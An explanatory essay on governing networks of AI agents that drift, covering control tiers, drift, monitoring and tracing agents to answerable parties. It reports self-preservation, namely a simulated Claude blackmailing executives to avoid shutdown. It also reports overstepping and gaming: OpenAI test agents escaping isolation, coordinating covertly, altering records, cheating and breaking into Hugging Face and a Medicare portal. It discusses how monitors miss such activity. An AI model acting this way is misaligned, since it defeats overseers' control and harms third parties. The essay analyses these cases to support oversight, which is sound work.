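# Can Consumers and Regulators Intervene When Networks of AI Agents Drift from Human Values?

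## Agent ecosystems, drift and the ways to intervene

An AI agent is a software system that pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions, such as running code, sending messages or paying for things, with little human supervision. Most current agents run on a large language model, the kind of model behind ChatGPT. Software around the model gives it the task, carries out the action it proposes, returns the result and repeats the cycle until the task ends. Agents that exchange messages, tasks, data or money form an agent ecosystem, or network. Different companies often build and run the agents in a network. Consumers and regulators may want to intervene when a network produces results that its users or the public would reject. Whether they can depends on who controls which agent, which can quickly become complicated even in an ordinary purchase.

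In a hypothetical purchase, a shopper tells an assistant app to buy a particular pair of running shoes for under $120. The app's agent messages an online retailer's agent, which requests that afternoon's price from a software firm's pricing agent and gets back $118. The retailer's agent then passes the order to a payments firm's agent, which charges the shopper's card. This takes a few seconds, and the shopper sees one line on a phone saying the shoes were bought for $118.

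Most of the pieces of an agent ecosystem already exist. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point to Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026 and lets some cardholders authorise an agent to complete purchases. The merchant and both banks can tell that an agent made the payment. Large retailers also run pricing systems that respond to competitors' live prices many times a day. Companies have been slower to connect such systems. In consultations with industry in mid-2026, Reid and colleagues found that firms rarely connected agents to one another on purpose, except in coding tools, and tightly restricted customer-facing agents.

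### Who is involved in one purchase

Each of the four agents has a developer, the company that trained the model it runs on. The four agents may have different developers or share one. Each agent also has an operator, the person or organisation that sets it to work. Here the operators are the assistant company, the retailer, the pricing firm and the payments firm. The retailer's agent is also an orchestrator, meaning that it divides the task and assigns parts of it to other agents. A host supplies the computers that run an agent, and is often a cloud company that knows little about what the agent is doing.

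The shopper is the user. Someone who buys the same shoes that afternoon without using an agent, at the price the pricing agent has just set, is an affected outsider. Both are consumers, but the shopper has an account, a receipt and someone to complain to about the agent, while the outsider probably does not know that an agent was involved.

One person can also hold several roles. Someone who installs OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on a home computer is its user, operator and host at once, and no compliance department has to approve what it does.

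Legal terms divide the chain a little differently. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) distinguishes three roles in the European Union's AI Act: the provider of a general-purpose model (the developer above), the provider of a system that uses the model, and the deployer (the operator). The assistant company would likely be both system provider and deployer. Lawyers who draft contracts may use "developer" more broadly. In Mayer Brown's *Contracting To Address Agentic AI Governance* (2026), the developer may have to test the agent system and keep its documentation and logs, while the deployer decides how to use it, manages its instructions and answers end users' requests about their data.

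No one involved in the purchase sees all of it. The assistant company sees its own exchange with the retailer, the pricing firm sees a request for a price, and the payments firm sees an amount and a card. *Operationalizing the EU AI Act for Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Nugteren's brief for the Quebec research institute Mila, explains that the user sees only one interface, though the agent behind it may have passed queries to specialist agents or its output may have been changed later. This makes it hard to assign responsibility for a bad purchase.

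### How control falls away across three tiers

Reid and colleagues sort networks into three tiers, according to the minimum governance that any two interacting agents have in common.

Under singular governance, one organisation governs every agent. An insurer that processes claims with its own agents is a typical case. It sets each agent's objectives and permissions and controls the channels between them, so it has the authority to pause the work, withdraw an agent's access to a tool or roll back what the agents have done. But its staff can't keep up, because agents act faster than people can review, and a reviewer with a long queue of approval requests tends to approve them by reflex. Stopping one agent may also leave the helper agents it launched running, unless the organisation has designed the shutdown to include them. The organisation has all the authority it needs to fix these problems,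 and can do so by spending money or slowing down.

Federated governance begins when several organisations put agents into a shared environment under agreed rules, such as the terms of an online marketplace. The Australian report's closest everyday parallel is a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which two national regulators and two air traffic control systems handle routinely because they all work within one international framework. Each organisation controls its own agents but not the shared environment as a whole. It cannot read the other organisations' instructions or logs, or undo on its own anything that has passed between organisations.

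Reid and colleagues illustrate the loss with a company whose purchasing agent negotiates for server hardware over several days. The company mistakenly authorises $20,000 and corrects the limit to $10,000 partway through. The agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes the deal above the new limit. If both agents had belonged to the same firm, a manager could have cancelled the order, but the buyer has to go through the marketplace's dispute process with no guarantee of success.

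Open environments lack even a marketplace. Agents deal with unfamiliar counterparties on the public internet, and no central body can hear disputes, expel offenders or require agents to carry an identity. Some operators voluntarily adopt shared standards, but these help only among the operators that adopt them. An organisation can do little more than confine its own agent to narrow tasks and treat every counterparty as potentially hostile. If a failure spreads through infrastructure that many agents share, no single operator can halt it.

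The tier of the shoe purchase depends on how the shopper's agent connects. Contracts bind the retailer to the pricing firm and the payments firm, so those links are federated. The link to the shopper's agent is also federated if the agent logs in under the retailer's terms of use and can be relied on to keep to them, but it is open if the agent simply uses the public website. Since the weakest shared governance decides the tier, that one link changes what the retailer can count on. The retailer may not notice. Reid and colleagues warn that a company that built its service for human customers can believe it governs every agent involved when a customer has brought their own.

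The framework is meant for policymakers, researchers and organisations that deploy agents. Its usefulness to consumers and regulators is limited because it leaves out dealings between two consumers' agents and makes no policy recommendations. It is good at showing where a firm's control ends and which gaps nobody is yet in a position to fill, but it leaves the question of how the law should deal with those gaps to legal scholars and regulators.

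### Drift, and what agents drift from

Drift is a change by which agents' conduct, alone or together, departs from a stated reference. It can be intentional or unintentional, and whether conduct counts as drift depends on the reference chosen. A pricing agent that gets $118 from a shopper who could have paid $95 elsewhere serves the retailer well but not the shopper. This section separates four cases, mainly because different people have a reason to intervene in each.

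**Departure from the operator's instructions.** Anthropic told its Claude model to run an office vending machine at a profit. Gardhouse and colleagues recount that the agent sold novelty metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to employees who asked, and finished the month with a loss. A later version did much better in Anthropic's offices, then lost over $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal* and gave away a PlayStation 5. Groups of agents can also depart from their instructions together. In the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat, one agent invented a contact list of 93 people and another created an empty file with a matching name. Reid and colleagues report that four agents then spent four days looking for the list, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. The operator bears much of the harm in cases like these,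 so it has a strong reason to intervene.

**Obedience to the operator against the user's interests.** Suppose the retailer pays the assistant company for referrals, and the company instructs its agent to try that retailer first and stop looking once it finds a price under the shopper's limit. The agent complies, and the shopper pays $118 without hearing about the $95 pair. The company would find no malfunction if it checked, and it profits from the arrangement, so only the user, or somebody acting for the user, has a motive to object.

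One well-known experiment falls between these two cases. Anthropic gave Claude a broad goal in a simulated company and access to emails showing that the company's leaders planned to shut it down. The agent threatened to disclose personal information unless they cancelled the plan. Nobody had ordered blackmail, so this was hardly obedience, but Gardhouse and colleagues treat it as pursuit of the assigned goal by means that no reasonable user would have intended. An operator's instructions are a usable reference only if they include the limits that the operator took for granted.

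**Conduct contrary to law or public values.** The operator and the user may both be content with such conduct. For example, a shopper's agent might claim a student discount the shopper isn't entitled to. The shopper saves some money, the assistant company keeps a happy customer, and the retailer loses money. Reid and colleagues note that researchers have seen agents bargain in bad faith in simulated trading, so the example is plausible, though simulations are weak evidence of how often this happens in real shops. Delegating the act to software does not remove the legal duty. Poultney (2026), in *Agentic AI Is Not Outside Existing Rules, Regulators Say*, reports that four leading regulators consider organisations that deploy agents still responsible for complying with existing law.

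**Agents can cause harm together even when each one follows its instructions.** For example, several retailers might each tell a pricing agent to maximise their own margin. Each agent learns from its records that rivals match price cuts and often follow price rises, so it stops cutting. Prices settle above the competitive level, although the agents never communicate. Something similar seems to have happened in German petrol retailing. Reid and colleagues cite a study in which margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three competitors after those competitors adopted pricing algorithms, which had no explicit channel for communicating. Those algorithms were not language-model agents, for which the evidence so far comes from simulations.

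Nugteren offers two further examples. In the Flash Crash of 2010, one sell order set off a chain of reactions among trading programs that briefly erased nearly $1 trillion in market value, although no individual program malfunctioned. This is a good precedent for the mechanism, though it again involves older and narrower software. The second example is weaker for this purpose because it comes from a paper on adversaries who misuse combinations of models. When researchers combined two language models that were each safe alone, they produced vulnerable code in 43% of cases, against under 3% separately. The experiment shows that testing models one at a time can miss a danger, but not that harmless instructions go wrong by themselves.

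The pricing case is the hardest of the four to correct from inside, because the operators gain from it and consumers pay, including the outsider who bought the shoes by hand. It is also awkward for the law. Franklin and Rachman (2026), in *Q&A*, interview the philosopher Christian List about whether a group can itself count as an agent. They start from the problem that laws deal with individuals or organisations, and a swarm of agents is not obviously either.

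### Why "human values" is too vague a reference

It is hard to define drift as a departure from human values because people disagree about those values, and not only in marginal cases. Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of an agent that allocates scarce housing assistance. It has to weigh efficiency against equity and local priorities, and no single allocation is unambiguously correct. A tenants' group and a finance ministry could look at the same list of recipients and disagree about whether anything had gone wrong. On a smaller scale, people disagree about whether changing the price of the shoes with the afternoon's demand is fair or gouging.

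If an official could halt a network of agents merely because it had departed from human values, the official would be settling the dispute over what those values are. Requiring the official to cite a stated reference gives people something specific to argue about. The reference could be an instruction that somebody wrote, an interest that the user can confirm, a statute, or a public commitment such as the protection of fundamental rights, which is among the AI Act's objectives. The drawback is that agents can hurt people in ways that no rule yet covers. Those people then have to argue for a new rule, since they cannot show that anyone broke an existing one.

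### Five ways to intervene

The possible interventions run from looking to ending.

| Intervention | What it means | In the shoe purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Obtain and examine an agent's records, instructions, messages or behaviour | The shopper obtains the messages between the app's agent and the retailer's |
| Override | Cancel or replace one decision or action while the agent keeps running | The retailer cancels the order |
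| Restrict | Narrow what the agent may do, for instance its budget, tools or trading partners | The shopper's bank caps purchases by agents at $50 |
| Suspend | Halt an agent or service for a time, with the means to restart it | The pricing firm takes its agent offline during an inquiry |
| Shut down | End an agent's or model's operation, including its ability to act through accounts it holds | The pricing firm ends the agent and cancels its credentials, the digital keys to the retailer's systems |

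The interventions are listed in order of severity, which is a poor guide to how difficult they are. The assistant company can probably shut down its own agent with a single command. Overriding the $118 payment sounds much milder, but once the money has reached another firm, it requires that firm's cooperation. Stronger steps also don't include the weaker ones, so shutting down the shopping agent does not bring back the $118. Strong steps also affect bystanders, since suspending the payment agent would stop sales at every other shop that uses it.

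The choice of intervention also depends on the kind of drift. A lower spending limit may be enough for an agent that ignores its budget, but it does nothing about an agent that follows an instruction to serve a referral deal. Somebody has to find that instruction and change it. When several pricing agents have settled on a high price together, suspending one of them may not lower the price.

### The right to intervene and the ability to do it

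Someone may have the legal right to take one of these steps without the practical ability, or the ability without the right. The retailer has both over its own agent. If a court orders the pricing agent offline while a copy runs on a machine that nobody has located, the court has the right to stop that copy but not the ability. A cloud host can cut off an agent in seconds, but it may breach its contract with the operator if it does. Reid and colleagues see a similar problem at a larger scale, where it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it triggered a halt across infrastructure that many others rely on. The outsider who overpaid for shoes may have neither the right nor the ability to do anything.

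The gap can also open inside a single company, when a reviewer has a button to approve actions but none to stop them. Speed widens the gap, because agents make deals much faster than people can pursue a complaint, a contractual dispute or a court case, and the seller may have shipped the goods before the matter is resolved.

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that risk management suffers when different parties hold responsibility and practical control, citing US software providers that pushed this work onto end users. It is not clear that public authorities are better placed to manage these risks. Gardhouse and colleagues also argue that, under the AI Act, occasional oversight does not give regulators suitable tools to supervise agents or intervene when necessary.

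## Noticing that a network of agents has drifted

Detecting drift requires comparing what agents do with a baseline, meaning a rule or record of what they should be doing. Suppose a consumer agency suspects that pricing agents have pushed up the price of running shoes. It could compare each shop's margin on those shoes, and the average across the market, with the average margin in the year before shops installed the agents. The agency also has to decide how large a gap triggers an alarm and who will investigate it. If the threshold is too low, staff will spend their time investigating ordinary price changes. Shoppers will keep overpaying if the threshold is too high or the alarm goes to someone with no authority to act.

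### Choosing a baseline

Some baselines are easy to set. If an operator allows an agent to contact five addresses, a simple program can raise an alarm when the agent contacts a sixth. Checking whether an agent serves its user takes more work, because the agent's records may show only the shops it visited. A tester could have the assistant app buy the same shoes 100 times and count how often it misses a cheaper pair.

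Detecting collective drift usually requires a comparison with another time or another market. The study of German petrol stations, for example, compared margins before and after competing stations adopted pricing algorithms. Such comparisons can mislead if costs or demand also changed over the same period.

They also fail if the baseline moves with the agents. A monitor that raises an alarm when the price jumps 5% from the previous week will miss a rise of 1% a week, which would take the $118 shoes to about $198 in a year. With a fixed baseline, the alarm would go off in the fifth week. But a fixed baseline goes out of date, and whoever updates it has to judge whether the new price reflects higher costs or only the agents' drift.

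### Collective change that single-agent tests miss

Much of the research on bias in language models examines one model talking with one person. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) used a naming game to test whether groups of models behave differently from their members. At each step, two randomly chosen agents each picked a "name", which was a single letter, from a list of ten. If the letters matched, both agents gained 100 points, and if not, both lost 50. Each agent could see its last five games, including its partners' choices and its own score.

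The standard group had 24 agents running on the same model. The researchers repeated the game with three of Meta's Llama models and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They never told the agents that they belonged to a group, so each agent had a reason to match its current partner but none to seek a letter that everyone would use. Every group still settled on a single letter, as did groups of 200 agents and groups choosing from 26 letters.

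Agreeing on a letter is harmless, but groups kept favouring certain letters, which tests of individual agents can miss. In a simpler version with only the letters Q and M, agents with empty memories showed no statistically detectable preference, but groups of the same agents favoured one letter. Ashery and colleagues traced how this happened with Llama 3.1 agents, which chose M 50.8% of the time in their first game, 48.7% in their second and 56.3% in their third.

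The bias came from how the agents reacted to their earlier games. An agent that had played M while its partner played Q, then Q while its partner played M, chose M in the next game 85% of the time. When the researchers swapped the letters in that history, the agent chose Q only 45% of the time. An unbiased agent would have produced the same figure in both cases. Agents that started with a blank memory showed no sign of this bias.

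A tester could find the bias in a single agent by feeding it made-up histories of games. That works when there are two letters and the agent remembers two games. With ten letters and five remembered games, there are ten billion possible histories, so it is more practical to run the group and observe what the agents do.

The researchers also tested how easily a settled group could change. They added agents that always used the other letter and looked for the smallest share that would convert everyone else. That share ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group had started with. In the 48-agent group used for Llama 3, 2% is one agent. Groups running on Llama 3.1 abandoned the weaker letter without any such pressure. Laboratory experiments with people had suggested a threshold of about 25%, and a monitor that used that threshold for AI agents could raise the alarm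 far too late.

These experiments differ greatly from a market full of shopping agents. The models are now old, the agents in each group were copies of one model, and they met in random pairs to choose letters. Real agents have histories with particular partners and real money at stake. Critics also suspected data leakage, meaning that the models might be repeating something from their training data. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) defends the findings but accepts that more work is needed. Leakage could explain why groups reach agreement at all, but it less obviously explains a preference that appears only after a particular run of games. For detection, the origin of the preference matters less than the fact that tests of single agents did not reveal it.

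### Watching agents in the open on Moltbook

Moltbook, a Reddit-like discussion site for AI agents, launched in late January 2026 and gave researchers a much larger group to observe. In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed 148,000 agents there for one month and examined their apparent motives, the norms of each community, the effect of incentives, and the spread of emotion. The agents responded strongly to social rewards, moved towards the norms of the community they posted in, and enforced those norms on agents from other communities.

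This suggests that agents also adapt to one another outside the laboratory, but it is weaker evidence about drift. Feng and colleagues only observed the site, so they could not remove the rewards from one group and compare it with another. Public posts also leave out each owner's instructions, so they don't show whether an agent that starts to copy its neighbours' style has departed from those instructions or is following them exactly.

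It's also easy to read too much into what agents write. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) divides Moltbook's first days into three phases: tribal bonding, institution building and, from the fifth day, a stable society. Agents produced what looked like governance, religion and mutual aid, but the paper argues that much of this was an "illusion of sociality", because the posts had the form of social life without its substance. A monitor that counted posts about founding a government would therefore have raised an alarm with little reason.

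It is also unclear how much of the activity came from the agents. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) describes Moltbook as a site with over two million registered agents and no human users in the interaction. *Agents in the Wild* says that people cannot post directly but can act through their AI assistants, so an owner can ask an agent to post something alarming. Outsiders may have been able to do the same with other people's agents. *Form Without Function* (2026) cites a report by the security company Wiz about an exposed Moltbook database with millions of the digital keys that programs use to identify themselves. Wiz called the site a social network that "any human can control".

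*The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites an analysis in which the top 10% of posts received 96.64% of all upvotes. If a monitor sampled posts at random, about nine-tenths of its sample would come from the other 90%, which together received under 4% of upvotes. Checking popular posts first makes more sense for finding ideas that spread by attention, though it would miss agents that coordinate in a thread nobody else reads.

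### How many alarms are real

Even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms when harmful actions are rare. Suppose a network takes 1,000,000 actions a day and 100 of them are harmful. A monitor that catches 95% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the others would flag 95 harmful actions and 9,999 harmless ones each day, so about 99% of its alarms would be false.

- It catches 95 harmful actions and misses five.
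- It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless actions, which adds 9,999 false alarms.
- Staff receive 10,094 alarms, of which 95, or about 0.9%, are real.

If each alarm takes five minutes to check, the day's alarms take about 840 hours, which is a full day's work for more than 100 people. Staff who find nothing wrong 99 times out of 100 will probably start to dismiss alarms without much thought.

Catching more of the harmful actions barely helps, because a monitor that caught all 100 would still raise 9,999 false alarms. Reducing the share of harmless actions it flags from 1% to 0.01% helps far more, leaving about 100 false alarms and 95 real ones. A second monitor that rechecks every alarm can have a similar effect. If it is as accurate as the first and makes its mistakes independently, about 90 real alarms and 100 false ones remain. Two monitors built on the same language model would likely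 share some mistakes, so the gain would be smaller.

The operator can also count alarms by agent. Suppose 1,000 agents take 1,000 actions each a day, and a harmless agent sets off about ten false alarms. If one agent is responsible for all 100 harmful actions, it sets off about 104 alarms and stands out. But if 100 agents take one harmful action each, each sets off about 11, which is too close to ten to distinguish them from harmless agents. The operator would have to look for something the 100 agents have in common, such as a file they all open or an address they all write to.

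No single alarm level is right everywhere. Pausing a test by mistake may waste a few hours of computing, while pausing a payment agent by mistake stops sales at every shop that uses it. False alarms mostly hurt the operator, while missed alarms often hurt outsiders, so an operator left to itself has a reason to set the level too high.

People must also be able to act on an alarm. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber-security agency, suggests that organisations combine live monitoring and alerts with logs of what agents did and a way to interrupt or halt the agents.

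### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit flaws in software. It meant the agents taking the test to have no contact with one another or the internet. The agents got around both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for ways to cheat on the test. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) gives a detailed chronology, so readers can follow who knew what at each stage.

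| Date in 2026 | What happened | What people knew |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run leaves a message asking other agents for a missing file | OpenAI's report mentions nobody who noticed |
| About 26 May | Agents use an improvised message board and reach the internet | An internal OpenAI team sees an agent doing both |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert about activity in the research network | Responders trace it to the test and find the message board; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
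| 5 July | An alert follows the failure of a shared service under heavy use by agents | Responders find that agents have taken control of the service, and take it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber-security tests | The leaders responsible for incident response don't realise that the message board matters |
| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems | OpenAI does not know |
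| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion | The public knows of the attack but not that OpenAI's agents carried it out |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask about its own data | OpenAI still does not suspect its own agents |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to the test, and staff begin to stop it | OpenAI sees no connection with Hugging Face yet |
| 20 July | The two companies compare what they have found | OpenAI concludes that its agents were probably responsible and tells Hugging Face |

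OpenAI told the public on 21 July, 70 days after the first message between agents and more than three weeks after staff had looked into the 27 June alert and let the test continue.

Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later examined the agents' behaviour on terms agreed with OpenAI. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they estimated that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, that these agents sent over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 agents joined the attack. The figures are uncertain partly because some of the agents' records were incomplete or altered.

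OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, so a reviewer who opened a handful of records at random could easily have missed the agents on the board. Reading one agent's record closely might not have revealed much either. Wijk and colleagues describe agents that risked failing their own tasks to run experiments whose results would help the others. On its own, such an agent just looks like it is doing badly. One agent became a coordinator and, while active, sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the board. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that traced back to it.

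A simple count of incidents could have misled OpenAI too. When OpenAI reviewed a training run for the main model involved, it found that the overall rate of unauthorised communication had stayed fairly flat, but the more serious kind, such as agents sharing data they should not have shared, had risen sharply.

In July, the science news site Scimex published a reaction from an expert who drew a similar lesson. The danger developed over a sequence of actions, so evaluators need to examine an agent's whole sequence of actions, because a single output or benchmark score cannot capture it.

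But better measurement would not have solved the problem on 27 June, because responders had already connected the suspicious activity with the test and the message board. The activity was most likely allowed to continue because the baseline was poor. A test that asks agents to attack software will produce alerts that look like attacks, and staff may have taken these for normal. The warnings had also reached different people. A team saw the board in May and responders found it in June, yet in early July the leaders who ran incident response did not understand how significant it was. OpenAI accepts that some of the early signals could have led to a faster response.

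IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) recommends that organisations set clear thresholds in advance for when unexpected agent behaviour, such as scanning or unauthorised access, becomes an incident. With such thresholds, the on-call staff would not have had to decide on the spot how worried to be.

### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI has since adopted something close to this. It is extending monitors that read a model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before acting) and the actions that follow. The company aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting worrying activity. The most severe alerts, such as those for a breach of a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour. If the safety, security and research teams then cannot show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert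 is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers.

On 27 June, the test continued because nobody had a strong enough reason to stop it. Under the new rule, staff would have to show that a severe alert was false before continuing. The rule should also reduce delays like the one on 19 July, when more than five hours passed between the alert and the first steps to stop the test.

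The rule can only work for rare alerts. The monitor in the invented example would raise an alarm every eight or nine seconds, and a company that paused for each one would never run anything. OpenAI therefore depends on its monitors to rank alerts correctly, because an alert they rank too low does not start the 30-minute clock. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. That is encouraging, but OpenAI made the estimate after studying this incident in detail, and the next one may look different. The rule is also OpenAI's own policy, and its staff decide whether to pause.

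### The Medicare portal

About three weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion, another OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. The agent's task was to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one government body, it retrieved both public and non-public data from a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. The breach happened on 18 June UTC, early on 19 June in Canberra.

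Nobody noticed the intrusion for almost eight weeks. OpenAI found it on 11 August while reviewing the activity of models in training, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026). The tabled documents show that OpenAI had recorded it internally by 12 August. The review covered billions of agent runs, and detection is difficult at that scale. A monitor that wrongly flagged 1% of a billion runs would produce ten million false alarms.

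OpenAI then took another 30 days to tell the Australian government. On 10 September, it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for security tips from the public. The email arrived at 2.42 am, and staff found it almost 36 hours later in a daily check of the inbox. They confirmed the weakness in the portal on 15 September. Information Age reports that the Prime Minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator learned of the incident nine days after the email. The public heard about it on 24 September.

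Eighty-three days passed between the intrusion and the email, and OpenAI knew about the intrusion for the last 30. Better monitoring could have shortened only the first 53 days. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told reporters he was deeply disappointed by the delay, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). But no rule had set OpenAI a deadline. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that in October, OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to parliament that telling the government was at their discretion. They said they would welcome a law that required it.

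The Australian government has promised such a law and plans to introduce it in 2027. In November 2026, it accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the incident. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the recommendations ask officials to consider reporting deadlines but do not create a duty to report.

OpenAI may have become faster since then. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the parliamentary committee that the company now monitors models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unexpected internet contact. He said this had allowed OpenAI to notify New South Wales of another improper access within 48 hours. Infobae also reports that Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of conversation records after the Hugging Face incident and found no similar intrusions into Australian sites. Both claims come from the companies,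 and outsiders have few ways to check them.

### What an outsider could have noticed

For most of the Hugging Face incident, outsiders had nothing to notice. The message board was on a server inside OpenAI, where no consumer or regulator could have read it. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data or on its products, so customers had no fault to report.

There were a few traces elsewhere. On 26 May, agents used other people's Hugging Face accounts. An account holder who checked might have found a repository they had not created, but it would have looked like ordinary account theft. In July, Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it three days before the alert that led OpenAI to its own agents. Hugging Face's investigation also found the name of an OpenAI server. The explanation became clear on 20 July, when OpenAI found stolen credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced.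 Each company had needed the other's evidence, so a regulator that could question only one of them might have been unable to work out what had happened.

In the Medicare case, Services Australia had the best chance of any outsider to notice the breach, because the agent had used its server. It failed to notice in the almost three months before OpenAI's email arrived. A public statistics portal receives requests all day, and an agent researching health spending looks much like a person doing the same until it goes beyond the public pages. Albanese said the government's investigation would examine why its systems had missed the breach. Patients could not have helped detect it, since the data were aggregated and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

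Pricing agents are easier to watch from outside because shops publish their prices. A shopper sees only a few prices, but a consumer group could collect thousands of receipts, and a competition authority could record prices from shop websites every hour without asking permission. If the authority also had wholesale costs, it could measure margins across the market and notice a rise that it could not detect by examining any single shop's agent. It would still not know which shops used agents or who operated them.

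## Tracing an agent's action to someone answerable

A complaint or an order must be addressed to a person or organisation that can act on it or pay for the harm. An agent is not a legal entity, so a court can't fine it or hold it in contempt. The right addressee also depends on what the complainant wants. A cloud host may be able to cut off an agent quickly but owe nothing for the damage already done, while the operator may owe compensation but take days to respond.

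Suppose a small online shoe shop goes offline because a badly configured price-monitoring agent is requesting its pages thousands of times a minute. The shop wants the agent stopped the same day and wants compensation for its lost sales, but it doesn't know who runs the agent or which company's model the agent uses.

### Following the agent back from the shop

The shop starts with its server log, which lists each request's time and source IP address (the number of an internet connection). The requests may also include the name of an AI system, but any program can send a false name. If the agent logged in, the shop can find the account and close it, but the account may lead only to a made-up name and an email address, and the agent can still use other shops.

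The IP address may lead to a cloud host, which knows who pays for the machine. Hosts don't normally give customers' names to strangers, so the shop would probably need a court order or help from the police. An address can also change, or several customers can share it.

| Link | Who holds the record | Can the shop obtain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | The shop logs the requests, and the operator may log what the agent did | Only its own log |
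| Credential | Whoever issued it, which is the shop if the agent logged in there | Yes, but it may lead only to a pseudonym |
| Operator | The operator has the agent's instructions and settings | Only by asking or suing, once the shop knows whom to ask |
| Host | The host has the customer's name and payment details | Usually only through legal process |
| Developer | The developer can link each use of the model to an account, if it also runs the model for customers | Usually only through legal process |

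Even a helpful developer would struggle with the shop's request. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, note that the company running the model sees what the agent sends to the model and which account it uses, but not what the agent does elsewhere. The shop sees only the page requests, so its log contains nothing the company could use to work out which of its many customers to look for. Hugging Face had the same difficulty with the July attack.

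Chocron and colleagues propose planting a signal that will appear in both sets of records. An authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, would add an invented product name to a page the agent is about to read. The agent would pass the name to its model, and the company could then search a few minutes of logs for it. To make a chance match unlikely, the body can plant several signals chosen secretly from a larger set. Choosing five from a list of 100, for example, gives about 75 million combinations.

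In the researchers' own tests, this method found the right session almost every time when the operator did not try to avoid detection. An operator who did try could put a program in front of the model to strip out odd names. To counter this, the researchers use features that the agent needs for its task, such as a particular combination of subject, layout and style on a web page, so that removing them also makes the agent worse at its job.

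The method depends on the company keeping logs and searching them honestly, and on the agent still being active when somebody plants the signal. It would suit the shop on Saturday afternoon, but it would have done little for Services Australia, which learned about the Medicare breach long after it happened. Chocron and colleagues accept that investigators can already trace individual incidents by combining records from several companies, but they expect agents to cause too many incidents for that to remain practical.

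### Identifiers, registries and contacts

Agent identifiers would link an agent to someone answerable before anything went wrong. Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, proposed giving an ID to each instance of an AI system, which is roughly one chat session or one run of an agent for one user. A model's name would be too broad an identifier, because thousands of people may run the same model with different instructions. An aircraft's tail number similarly identifies one plane and leads to its maintenance history.

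The ID would contain a unique string and link to other information, such as the agent's past incidents, any agents that created it, and any it created. Chan and colleagues imagine a user whose agent launches several helper agents, perhaps through different AI companies, to make scam phone calls. The telephone company records each helper's ID with its calls. When victims complain, the police take those IDs to the AI companies and follow the links back to the original agent and its user. The police could probably trace IP addresses instead, so Chan and colleagues claim only that IDs would save time in this case.

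An ID is useful only if other people can check it. An attacker might alter one in transit, forge one in someone else's name, or attach a genuine ID to a different agent. Encryption and digital signatures can deal with much of this, but they can fail, and an innocent user could then be accused. Chan and colleagues therefore advise against treating an ID as conclusive evidence.

An agent's ID doesn't have to name anyone. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) describe a separate step called identity binding, in which somebody verifies who a person or company is and links them to the agent. They compare this to a number plate, which lets the authorities find a driver without displaying the driver's name.

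A registry stores such records where others can look them up. *AICID* (2026) describes a prototype registry for AI systems that contribute to scientific papers. Each system gets a permanent number and a public profile that lists its name, type, model version, human operator and published work. A journal could check the number when it receives a manuscript. For the shoe shop, the profile would also need to list a contact who can pause the agent on a Saturday.

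Somebody also has to check the messages sent to that contact, or a warning can sit unread, as OpenAI's email about the Medicare portal did. In 2025, Chan and colleagues found that several civil-society groups collected reports of AI incidents, but nothing committed governments or companies to respond. They also warned that agents could flood a reporting system with convincing false reports, making real ones harder to find.

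### A purchase that passes through three firms

An identifier shows which agent acted but not who authorised the action. *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem* (Tang and Saadé, 2026), a paper funded by Microsoft, explains that ordinary account records are not enough because an agent may log in once and then take thousands of actions, for more than one person and through other agents it manages. Investigators therefore need to know who authorised the agent, where it ran, how it was set up and which rules applied to it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) proposes an auditable chain with one entry for every handoff between agents.

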